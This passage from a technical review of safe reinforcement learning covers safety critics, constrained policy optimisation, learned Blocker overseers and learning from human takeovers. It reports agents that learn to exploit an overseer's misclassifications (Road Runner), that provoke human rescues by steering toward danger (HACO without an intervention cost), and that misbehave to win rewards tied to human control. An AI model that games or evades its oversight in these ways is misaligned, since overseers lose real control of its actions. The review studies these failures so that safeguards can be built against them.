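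where c is 1 if the state is a violation and 0 otherwise. The episode ends at a violation. As training proceeds, the estimated risk spreads backwards from each recorded crash to the actions that led to it. The critic can thus learn that a car 10 metres from a wall at 20 m/s is in trouble, provided the data contain similar crashes.

The discount γ determines how early the filter reacts. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the filter reacts when Q exceeds 0.2. A collision that is certain to happen in 20 steps has a Q of 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, so the filter does nothing until the collision is 15 steps away. With γ = 1, Q is the probability that a violation will ever occur.

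Even with a critic, the filter must find a better action when the critic's estimate is too high. The methods below differ in how they find one.

**Resampling.** Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, draw actions from the policy until the critic's risk estimate for one of them is below a threshold. In practice they draw up to 100 and execute the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if that risk is above the threshold. The agent therefore always has an action to take, but the filter can choose only among actions that the policy is likely to propose. If these are all bad, the least bad one may still cause a crash.

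The critic is "conservative" because it is trained to overestimate risk. An extra term in the training objective pushes its risk estimates up for actions the current policy would choose and down for actions in the recorded data. The two effects cancel for familiar actions, so the estimates rise mainly for unfamiliar ones.

The threshold also adapts after each round of training. It equals (1 − γ) times the amount by which the permitted failure probability, 0.03 in the main experiments, exceeds the failure rate in the previous round. If 1 percent of episodes in that round failed and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. If 5 percent failed, the threshold is negative, so no action can pass and the filter always executes the least risky action it has drawn.

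Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. Failure rates were up to 50 percent lower than with earlier safe exploration methods, and task performance was similar or better. The agent still failed quite a few times when the permitted probability of failure was zero, mostly early in training, when the critic was inaccurate.

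The method does come with a high-probability bound on the failure rate of each new policy. One term of the bound is

√(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits how much the policy may change in one update and ε is the largest resulting change in expected risk in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this term is about 1,400 × ε. A change of 0.001 in a single state would push the bound above 1, where it says nothing, unless the critic's deliberate overestimation offset it. A second result is about the total number of failures. If the permitted probability shrinks at the right rate, that total grows at most with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as much experience brings at most about twice as many failures.

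In Recovery RL, a task policy pursues only the reward, and a recovery policy takes over whenever the critic's risk estimate for the proposed action exceeds a threshold. The recovery policy is also trained with reinforcement learning, to minimize this estimate. Unlike resampling, it can find evasive actions that the task policy would almost never propose. The task policy learns from its proposed actions instead of the executed ones, one of the options compared in the previous section.

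Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic and the recovery policy before the task begins, using recorded examples of violations. These examples can come from a robot's earlier accidents or from controlled demonstrations under human supervision, and they need not show how to do the task. Some of the necessary failures therefore happen where people can limit the damage. The critic and the recovery policy continue to learn afterwards, and the agent may still encounter dangers that the recordings did not cover.

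The researchers compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods in six simulated settings and on a real surgical research robot, which had to avoid obstacles using camera images. Recovery RL traded off task successes against constraint violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on the robot, though the robot still committed some violations.

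The Unrolling Safety Layer, which Linrui Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, adjusts the proposed action in small gradient steps that lower the critic's cost estimate, stopping when the estimate is acceptable or after a fixed number of steps. It does not assume that cost is linear in the action, and it is not limited to actions the policy is likely to sample. But the gradient may point the wrong way where the critic is inaccurate.

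### Constraints inside the policy update

Another approach is to train a policy that satisfies the constraint without a filter. The Lagrangian methods described earlier do this with a single penalty weight λ for all states. A car therefore has the same λ on an empty road as when passing a school, although it could use a lower λ on the empty road and may need a much higher one near the school.

Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), which Haitong Ma and colleagues proposed in 2021, replaces the single multiplier with a neural network λ(s) that gives each state its own. Training raises λ(s) in states where the expected future cost is above its limit and lowers it elsewhere. If no policy can satisfy the limit from some state, λ(s) keeps rising there, so very high values suggest that the state lies outside the safe set. Because the network must generalise across states, it can only approximate this behaviour.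 In the SCPO paper, Zhao and colleagues object that FAC's guarantee relies on strong assumptions.

SCPO instead limits the highest cost in an episode. This is awkward for reinforcement learning, whose standard tools estimate sums. SCPO gets around the problem by recording the highest cost so far, M, and adding it to the state. At each step it computes the increment

D = max(c − M, 0)

which is how far the new cost exceeds the old record.

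| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Highest so far, after the step | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Increment | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The increments add up to 0.5, the highest cost in the episode. An algorithm can therefore estimate their future sum the same way it estimates future reward. The policy needs M, the highest cost so far, as an input because a cost of 0.3 adds 0.1 if M is 0.2 but nothing if M is 0.5. The sum must not be discounted, because discounting would make it smaller than the true maximum.

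SCPO updates the policy in small steps, within a "trust region" where data from the old policy still say something about the new one. Its central result is an upper bound:

new expected maximum ≤ old expected maximum + estimated change + 2(H + 1) × ε × √(δ/2)

SCPO estimates the change from episodes run with the old policy. H is the number of steps in an episode, δ limits the average difference between the old and new policies' action probabilities (measured by KL divergence), and ε is the largest expected change in future increments in any one state. At each update, SCPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward that keeps the right-hand side at or below w. If it solves this problem exactly, every policy in training satisfies the constraint in expectation.

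In practice the algorithm uses approximations and sometimes finds no policy that meets the condition. It then makes an update that only reduces cost and, if necessary, accepts any small step that is estimated not to make things worse. Such failures are more common than the theorem might suggest. The experiments set w to zero, and since costs are never negative, the right-hand side can reach zero only if the new policy has no cost at all. In one task where Zhao and colleagues measured the true expected maximum, it was between 0.01 and 0.05. The guarantee therefore did not apply to those policies, even though the bound was accurate to about 0.001 after the early stages of training.

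All increments are zero once an episode has passed its most dangerous moment. The training data is therefore mostly zeros, and a network trained on it may learn to predict zero everywhere. SCPO discards enough of the zeros to balance the data. Without this step, a simulated drone earned less reward and its costs did not come as close to zero.

#### From the average to the whole distribution

ASCPO, SCPO's successor, replaces the limit on the expected maximum cost with the high-probability test introduced earlier, which limits the mean plus k times the variance. Zhao and colleagues split the variance into two parts: the average variance among episodes that begin in the same state, and the variance between the averages for different starting states. If a robot always has a maximum cost of 0 from one starting point and 0.2 from another, and the two are equally likely, the first part is 0 and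 the second is 0.01. ASCPO uses the old policy's data to derive an upper bound on each part for the new policy.

If an update satisfies the combined bound, the theorem guarantees that the highest cost in an episode stays within w with at least the chosen probability. The implementation departs from the theorem by treating two quantities in the bound as adjustable settings, though one should equal 1 in theory, and by replacing a maximum over states with an average, which gave better and more stable results. With an average, the bound can appear satisfied even when it fails in one state. The tested algorithm is therefore better described as inspired by the guarantee than as covered by it.

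### How the methods compared

Zhao and colleagues compared SCPO with eight other algorithms on 14 tasks in an extended version of Safety Gym. The obstacles were either hazards, which a robot can enter but which add a cost equal to its depth inside, or pillars, which add a cost of 1 for each step of contact. All the constrained methods had a cost limit of zero. The table below gives the average total cost per episode at the end of training for six of the tasks. TRPO is the standard algorithm without constraints.

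| Robot and obstacles | TRPO | Safety layer | Unrolling Safety Layer | FAC | CPO | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 3.48 | 1.53 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.53 | 10.04 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Drone, 1 hazard | 0.309 | 0.004 | 0.069 | 0.054 | 0.071 | 0.042 |
| Ant, 8 hazards | 0.19 | 4.13 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
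| Walker, 8 hazards | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

SCPO had the lowest cost on 12 of the 14 tasks, usually with about the same reward as the other methods. The safety layer had a lower cost on the remaining two, both with the drone. Each result is an average over only two training runs, so small differences mean little, but the gap in cost between SCPO and most of the other methods is large and appears with several kinds of robot.

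The swimmer and the ant were far less safe with the safety layer than with no constraint. Zhao and colleagues blame the layer's linear prediction, which is inaccurate when the dynamics are strongly nonlinear. Two features of the test may also have contributed. The layer was trained on data from an initial period of ordinary TRPO training instead of purely random actions, and Dalal and colleagues had found that the choice of data matters a great deal. The cost of a hazard was also zero until the robot was inside it, whereas the original layer used distances that give advance warning.

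The SCPO agent was still unsafe while learning, even though its final costs were low. In the task with eight pillars, its cost averaged 0.0024 per step over the whole of training. Each step of contact has a cost of 1, so the agent was touching a pillar for roughly 14,000 of its 6 million training steps, compared with about 127,000 for TRPO. This reduction of almost 90% is useful in a simulator, but 14,000 steps of contact would still be far too many for a real robot.

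On the humanoid robot, SCPO's ranking depends on how cost is measured. Its total cost per episode was higher than that of several other methods, but its average cost per step was the lowest. Zhao and colleagues explain that the robot took longer routes around the hazards, so its episodes had more steps in which to accumulate cost.

For ASCPO, they used 19 tasks and compared it with 11 other algorithms, including SCPO. The cost limit was again zero.

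| Robot and obstacles | TRPO | FAC | SCPO | ASCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 2.36 | 0.34 | 3.26 | 0.43 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Swimmer, 8 hazards | 0.78 | 0.67 | 1.01 | 0.76 |
| Drone, 8 hazards | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Walker, 8 hazards | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

ASCPO improved on SCPO in all six of these tasks, and on some its costs were close to zero. But it had little effect on the swimmer with eight hazards, and FAC did better with eight pillars, despite the earlier criticism of it. SCPO did much worse on two of the tasks than it had in the first study. With eight pillars, its cost rose from 0.26 to 3.26, higher than TRPO's. Both studies come from the same research group and use similar tasks, so a ranking from either one should be treated with caution.

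Zhao and colleagues also report a combined score, on which ASCPO scores far higher than every other method. One of the score's three parts is TRPO's cost divided by the evaluated algorithm's cost. On the swimmer task with one hazard, ASCPO's cost rounds to 0.0000, so this ratio exceeds 1,800. A few such tasks can dominate the average, so the individual results are more informative.

The ASCPO paper tests whether the method controls rare bad episodes as well as the average by running the trained policies of seven algorithms on four robots for 30,000 steps with each of three random seeds. ASCPO had the lowest mean cost and also limited the cost of its worst episodes. This supports constraining the variance, but the plots show the total cost of each episode, while the theorem concerns the worst step in an episode. The plots also do not show whether violations stay below a stated probability.

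A trained policy can still make mistakes, so Zhao and colleagues strongly recommend adding an explicit safety monitor when SCPO is used in a safety-critical system. Policy optimisation can reduce how often the monitor has to intervene but does not replace it.

### Failures that people recognise in images

All the methods described so far receive a cost or a failure signal from the environment. A simulator can provide one easily, but a robot handling an open bag of sweets has no sensor for "about to spill". A person can see from a camera image that the sweets are on the table, though that condition would be hard to write as a function of joint angles and positions.

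Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use such judgements to build a filter. They first train a world model, a neural network that compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. They then use recorded observations, labelled by whether they show a failure, to train a classifier that takes a latent state z and outputs a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative if z shows a failure.

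The filter then solves the reachability problem from the previous section inside the world model. The value V of a latent state is the worst margin on the safest path from there:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), highest V(z′) that any action can reach }

A bag that is still upright but has begun to slip may have a positive margin but a negative value, because no action can prevent the spill. A person therefore only has to label the spill, and the reachability calculation determines how early the robot must act to avoid it. The latent state has too many dimensions to compute V on a grid, so reinforcement learning approximates it. If the proposed action leads to a state with too low a value, the filter replaces it with the safest action it has learned.

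In simulation and on a real Franka robot arm, the filter helped prevent the arm from spilling the contents of a bag or toppling cluttered objects. It worked both when a person steered the arm remotely and when a learned policy controlled it. This extends reachability analysis to failures that engineers could hardly specify by hand, but the formal guarantee no longer holds, because the classifier may miss a failure, the world model may predict the wrong outcome, and the approximation of V may be inaccurate. The training data must also contain failures, so the robot has to be allowed to spill some bags while the data is collected.

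Errors in the world model are especially dangerous in unfamiliar situations, where the model may confidently predict a safe outcome. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses this with a filter that estimates how uncertain the model is about each prediction and treats predictions whose uncertainty exceeds a calibrated threshold as failures to avoid. In simulation and on a Franka arm, the filter steered the robot away from both labelled and unfamiliar hazards. It cannot distinguish harmless novelty from dangerous novelty, so it will also keep a robot with little training data away from many safe actions.

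## Can a human block every catastrophic action during training?

A filter that learns from camera images to prevent spills needs recordings of spills. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tried to train an agent without a single accident by having a person check every action. This worked for simple dangers in slowed-down video games, but it took hours of human attention per game, and they estimated that harder tasks would take months or years.

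### From a person to a classifier

At each step, the person sees the current state and the agent's proposed action. The person lets acceptable actions through and replaces a catastrophic one with a safe one before it reaches the environment. When an action is replaced, the agent receives a penalty instead of the usual reward. "Catastrophic" means unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is still learning is allowed to drive too slowly, but not to hit a pedestrian.

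No human can block every catastrophic action over the 100 million steps that an agent may need. Saunders and colleagues therefore record every state and proposed action, along with whether the person blocked it, and train a neural network called the Blocker on this record to predict the person's decision. Once the Blocker performs well on a held-out part of the record, it replaces the person permanently. It is a safety filter of the replacement type, but it relies on recorded human judgements instead of the model of the dynamics that the shields and barrier functions described earlier use.

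The Blocker outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Missing a catastrophic action is much worse than blocking a harmless one, which only slows the agent down. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it only until the agent has enough freedom to learn the task.

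A cautious threshold helps only if catastrophic actions score above it. They may not do so in situations unlike those in the record, and an agent that is still learning keeps reaching new situations. The paper suggests further periods of human oversight as the agent's behaviour changes, but the experiments used only one such period.

### Three Atari games

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophic. Two of the researchers acted as overseers for about four and a half hours per game, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

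| Game | Declared catastrophe | Replacement for a blocked action | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone near the bottom of the screen | Move up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | The agent has to choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

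Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Blocker did not noticeably hamper learning, and the agents in Pong and Space Invaders still learned to play well. In Road Runner it prevented 98 percent of deaths, but the agent still died once every 10,000 frames.

The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained on. One had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker stopped it every time. This suggests the Blocker had learned where the zone was and not just the habits of one agent. But the danger was very simple, since it depended only on the height of the paddle.

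### How training exposed the Blocker's mistakes

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird fleeing a coyote. Reinforcement learning agents often learn that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of level 1, where they score more easily than on level 2. The reward therefore favours dying, which the Blocker is supposed to prevent.

With the first version of the Blocker, deaths were rare for most of training. After about 16 million frames, they rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The agent had found a part of the screen that looked different from the recorded examples, where the Blocker let fatal actions through.

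The agent can learn to exploit the Blocker's errors without having any representation of the Blocker. Exploration occasionally produces a catastrophic action that the Blocker misclassifies as safe, and if that action leads to a higher score, training makes it more frequent. A very low error rate on recorded data therefore gives little assurance of safety, because the agent may learn to repeat the actions that the Blocker misclassifies.

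The researchers then searched the 20,000 training frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the network. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Careless labelling had evidently caused many of the deaths, though some still occurred.

### Why a penalty was not enough

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the agent could do without the Blocker if it had a strong enough reason to avoid catastrophes. In this comparison, a person again blocked catastrophic actions at first. Afterwards, the agent received a penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing stopped it from causing one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded the most the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe could never pay. (The algorithm for Space Invaders limited all rewards to between −1 and 1, which ruled out so large a penalty.)

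In all three games, the agent kept causing catastrophes at a low rate, when ideally it would have stopped after a few. The researchers suspected catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they have learned once their training data no longer include it. An agent that avoids a danger stops collecting examples of it. Further training on other examples then changes the network until the agent tries the dangerous action again.

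Another possible explanation was that the agent chose its actions partly at random. To separate the two explanations, the researchers took a trained Pong agent, left the Blocker in place and counted how many catastrophes the agent attempted per episode. They varied whether it chose at random or always took its most probable action, and whether it kept learning or was frozen by setting its learning rate to zero.

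| Choice of action | Still learning | Learning rate zero |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

While the agent was still learning, the rate was higher without the randomness. Freezing the network reduced the rate to a quarter in one case and to zero in the other. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3. These results fit forgetting well, although freezing the network would also prevent any other harmful effect of continued updates. Either way, an agent that has behaved safely for a long time may stop doing so while it is still learning, so the Blocker has to stay in place.

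### The cost of watching

The time a person spends on oversight is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophic examples were enough:

0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 s ≈ 4.4 hours

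The ratio ρ was this low only because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million s ≈ 110 days

of uninterrupted watching. Safer agents are thus more expensive to supervise in this way, and so are agents that learn faster, because they soon stop providing examples.

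The same effect appeared on a smaller scale in Space Invaders. After the person had blocked the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting examples for all three barriers would take 70 hours, and shortened this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right. They could not do this everywhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can fall from ledges in many different rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing it would take a year or more.

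Pong's 120 examples were also far too few to establish that the Blocker almost never fails. If a classifier catches all 120 of 120 new catastrophic actions, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5 percent (at 95 percent confidence). Showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 examples without an error, or roughly 46 days of watching even if catastrophic actions came up as often as they did in Pong. The best evidence for the Pong Blocker is that it stopped every attempt over long training runs with several agents, but collecting such evidence for a real system would mean risking an actual catastrophe.

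Human reaction time is another limit. Saunders and colleagues assume that a person needs at least a tenth of a second per observation, which rules out inherently fast tasks. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* calls continuous oversight infeasible, so it has people play for a few minutes in a learned simulator, where mistakes do no harm. For software agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says humans cannot approve each action as the chains of actions grow longer. It recommends that humans make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is.

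### Catastrophes that are decided earlier

All three Atari catastrophes were "locally avoidable", meaning that the agent could still prevent them just before they happened. In Pong, for example, the paddle could move up at the edge of the forbidden zone. The overseers only had to notice an imminent catastrophe, which didn't require being good at the game. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent lost points, a person would have to recognise that mistake, and the Blocker would have to learn to recognise it too. Driving involves both kinds of danger, and Saunders and colleagues expected their method to be more useful for the locally avoidable kind.

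In *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a person labels only the catastrophes themselves, such as contact with an obstacle, and a learned dynamics model predicts whether the agent is heading for one. Before each action, the system simulates several steps of the current policy in this model. An ensemble of four Blockers, trained separately on the human labels, estimates the probability of a catastrophe at each simulated step. If the highest estimate exceeds a threshold, a planner searches for a safer sequence of actions and executes the first action in it.

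The researchers tested this with two versions of a simple task in which a puck has to reach a target without touching a barrier. The puck's top speed in both is 0.025 units per step. In PuckWorld-H, it can change its speed by 0.025 per step, so it can stop at once. In PuckWorld-L, it can change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needs about 12 steps to stop from top speed and travels about 0.16 units while braking. The filter in this version looks 10 steps ahead, which covers 0.25 units at top speed, so it can detect the barrier while the puck still has room to stop.

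Xu and colleagues compared this method with their adaptation of the original scheme, which used the same Blockers and planner but did not look ahead. The adapted scheme prevented catastrophes in PuckWorld-H but did not reliably prevent them in PuckWorld-L or in three other tasks, where a robot arm or a four-legged robot had to avoid obstacles or boundaries. The look-ahead method had almost no catastrophes in either version of PuckWorld, and some, but considerably fewer than the adapted scheme, in the other tasks. The methods also differed in their penalties and exploration, but looking ahead probably mattered most, because the adapted scheme succeeded only where the agent could stop immediately. Looking further ahead than necessary added little safety.

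Human labelling took about three hours for the puck and the arm and five for the four-legged robot. Each label took a tenth of a second, because the person did not have to predict anything. To get enough examples, the researchers started some episodes near the obstacle and removed the penalty for hitting it, so the agent would not learn to avoid it. They also kept safe and unsafe experience in separate stores and trained on equal amounts of each, which counteracts forgetting.

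This division of labour weakens the promise of learning without accidents. A person who reacts only when the slow puck is about to touch the barrier is too late to prevent the collision, so the label only records it. The dynamics model also needs data, and Xu and colleagues began with 100,000 steps of random actions. In a real system, the accident records and backup controllers described earlier might replace these two phases. The filter's reach is also fixed in advance, so somebody has to know roughly how early the agent must react.

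*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) used a learned dynamics model two years earlier, mainly to save human time. A planner first uses the model to choose the agent's actions, and the successful episodes then serve as a starting point for an ordinary policy. A person blocks unsafe actions for the first 1,000 steps, after which a Blocker takes over. The table shows how many catastrophes occurred during training in two small grid worlds, where the agent had to avoid fire or water.

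| Method | Fire | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary policy with Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planner first | 49 | 100 |
| Planner first, with Blocker | 7 | 22 |

The planner reduced catastrophes even without a Blocker, and combining the two worked best. The planner also produced better training data for the Blocker. With 1,000 labelled steps from the water task, the Blocker reached 89 percent accuracy when the planner had chosen the actions and 78 percent when an ordinary policy had. The Blocker trained on the planner's data caught every unsafe action in a held-out test set, but the agent still ended up in the water 22 times, so the test score was a poor guide to safety in use, as it was in Road Runner.

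This Blocker evaluates only the proposed action, so it does not address catastrophes that earlier actions have made unavoidable. Xu and colleagues list it among the methods that struggle to avoid future disasters. The planner can look ahead, but it searches for reward, and the ordinary policy takes over after 200 episodes.

### Predicting interventions in 2025 and 2026

The more recent *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) also learns to predict when a person will step in, but it uses the prediction to help train the policy and, unlike the Blocker, does not check actions afterwards. It does not assume that the person sees each action before the robot takes it, because showing every action in advance would be slow and difficult. Instead, it assumes that people intervene when their own action would be enough better than the one they expect from the robot to justify the effort. For example, they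 are more likely to step in when a robot arm moves quickly towards a glass jar than towards a plastic one. The absence of an intervention is also informative, since it suggests that the person was satisfied.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people supervising agents on 400 website tasks and trained language models to predict when people would intervene. The best model had an F1 score of 0.30, only slightly above the 0.26 of a rule that predicts an intervention at every step. F1 combines the share of interventions that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect model. People differed a great deal, and some never intervened. The finished system uses the prediction to decide when to ask the user, so a false alarm briefly interrupts the user, while a missed intervention leaves the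 agent unchecked.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found a reason such predictions can be difficult. The eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm tended to step in when progress had stalled for a while, not in response to a single bad action. A predictor based on recent progress caught 61 percent of interventions, compared with 45 percent for one based on the quality of the current action. But more than four in five of the progress-based predictor's alarms were false.

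A Blocker that sees only the current state and action could not learn this pattern well. But these people were correcting a clumsy robot and decided for themselves how long to wait. The overseers in Pong enforced a fixed rule, so their decisions should be much easier to predict. Logs of everyday corrections are therefore a poor substitute for records of people blocking only catastrophes.

Another weakness of the original scheme is that the Blocker stays the same while the agent changes. *UniIntervene++* addresses this by continuing to train its learned overseer alongside the policy, which may help the overseer keep up with new behaviour. However, the review *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that neither human operators nor learned systems for requesting help have been shown to detect every unsafe state.

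*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proposes an algorithm that assigns a negative value to novelty itself. Its human mentor only has to know some safe action, not recognise every catastrophic one. The agent would then be cautious in an unfamiliar part of the screen, like the one where the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker. The drawback, as with the uncertainty-aware filter on the Franka arm, is that the agent also avoids harmless novelty.

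## How do agents learn from a human who takes over control?

The Pong agent learned from the overseer's blocks what to avoid, but not what a competent player would have done. A driver who takes the wheel provides more information. Suppose the agent holds its speed behind a braking lorry, and the human takes over, brakes for two seconds, steers into the next lane for one second and lets go. At ten decisions per second, the takeover yields 30 steps, each with a state, the action the agent proposed and the action the human executed. These steps contain rejected actions, corrections and a continuous demonstration of how to get out of danger, starting from a state the agent got into. The human also doesn't have to approve each action in advance, so the car can drive at normal speed.

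### Imitating the corrections

The simplest way to use this record is imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce human actions and needs no reward. A policy trained only on recorded demonstrations (behavioural cloning) makes small errors that lead to states the human never visited, where its errors grow. An older algorithm, DAgger, therefore lets the learner visit such states during training while an expert supplies the right actions. At each step, it executes either the learner's action or the expert's, chosen by a weighted random draw. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this random switching works poorly with human experts. A driver whose steering works only some of the time perceives a lag and may overcorrect, which makes the recorded actions worse and can destabilise the car.

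HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets the human decide when control switches. The agent drives the car until the human judges that the car has left the "permitted set" of states the human considers safe. The human then has uninterrupted control until the car is back in this set. The algorithm stores only the human's actions from these recoveries, adds them to the original demonstrations and retrains the policy.

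Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. They began with 10,000 demonstrated actions and added up to 2,000 corrections in each of five rounds. In test drives with a real car and simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the behavioural cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers caution that they had too little test data to draw firm conclusions. They also rule out the method for tasks where a human cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

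HG-DAgger leaves much of the available evidence unused because it does not learn from the actions the human rejected or from the stretches in which the agent drove well enough to be left alone.

### Human-AI Copilot Optimization

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) presents HACO, a method that learns from the human's corrections, the agent's rejected actions and the agent's driving when the human does not intervene. HACO receives no reward or cost function from the environment.

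The actions executed during training come from a mixture of two policies:

π_mixed(a | s) = π_agent(a | s) × [1 − I(s, a)] + π_human(a | s) × G(s)

The indicator I(s, a) is 1 if the human would reject action a in state s and 0 otherwise, and G(s) is the probability that the agent proposes an action the human would reject. Suppose the agent proposes accelerating with probability 0.7 and braking with probability 0.3, in a state where the human rejects acceleration and always brakes. Then G(s) is 0.7, but the car brakes every time because the human overrides every attempt to accelerate. The executed driving looks safe, although the agent alone would accelerate 70 percent of the time.

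HACO learns a "proxy value" Q(s, a), which replaces the expected return that an ordinary algorithm would estimate from rewards. At every step of a takeover, training reduces the difference

Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, human's action)

so that the human's action ranks above the agent's. This comparison is available only during takeovers. To extend it to the rest of the driving, the algorithm also moves the value of each executed action towards

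γ × average of [ Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action that the agent's policy might choose there. This is a standard reinforcement learning update with the reward left out. An action that leads to a highly valued state gains value itself, so information from a takeover spreads back to the steps before it.

The logarithm adds an entropy bonus, weighted by α, that rewards the agent for varying its actions. An agent that always did the same thing would rarely reach the states that receive a high value from the human's actions. Varied actions are normally risky in traffic, but here the human can take over when exploration becomes too risky.

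The last component is an intervention cost, which HACO charges only at the first step of a takeover:

C = 1 − cosine of the angle between the agent's action and the human's

Each action is treated as an arrow with a steering and an acceleration component. The cost is 0 if both arrows point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions, for example if the agent accelerates and the human brakes. Later steps cost nothing, because the agent's first rejected action is what triggered the takeover. A second learned function, Q_int, estimates the discounted total of future intervention costs, and the policy maximises

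Q − α log π − Q_int

This cost measures disagreement with the human, not danger. It also ignores the length of the arrows, so an agent that brakes gently when the human brakes hard incurs zero cost. The agent can learn to brake harder only from the proxy values.

People react with a delay, so the agent may already be correcting its mistake when the human takes over. A fixed cost of 1 per takeover would be simpler, but it would punish that correction. When Li and colleagues tried it, the agent learned to stay at its starting point. With the cosine, the cost is small or zero if the agent is already braking when the human starts to brake.

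### Why agents learn to provoke takeovers

When Li and colleagues removed the intervention cost, the agent drove straight towards the edge of the road. It never reached its destination in tests without the human.

The mixed policy explains this. Whenever the agent headed for the edge during training, the human took over and drove well. The proxy value describes what the agent and the human achieve together, and together they do well after such a manoeuvre. Without the human, the car goes off the road. The Road Runner agent in the previous section exploited the Blocker's errors, but here the agent learns to depend on rescues even though they are prompt and correct.

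Rewards can also teach an agent to provoke takeovers. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, considered giving the agent a reward of +1 for every step under human control, but in a preliminary experiment the agent learned to misbehave constantly so that the human would always take over. A reward of −1 for each rejected action is hard to use instead, because the standard update requires the state that follows an action. The rejected action never took effect, so that state is unknown, and trying the action out could be dangerous.

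HACO's intervention cost avoids this difficulty because it applies at the moment the human takes over. As training continued, the human had to take over less and less.

### Fewer crashes in training, but not afterwards

Li and colleagues evaluated HACO in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates separate roads for training and testing. They counted a collision with a vehicle or an obstacle as a violation. The human supervised the agent for about 50 minutes, using a steering wheel and pedals to control the car for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps. The table also includes two versions of SAC, both with access to the simulator's reward and cost.

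| Method | Training steps | Violations in training | Violations per test episode | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, collisions subtracted from reward | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 2.38 | 0.04 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
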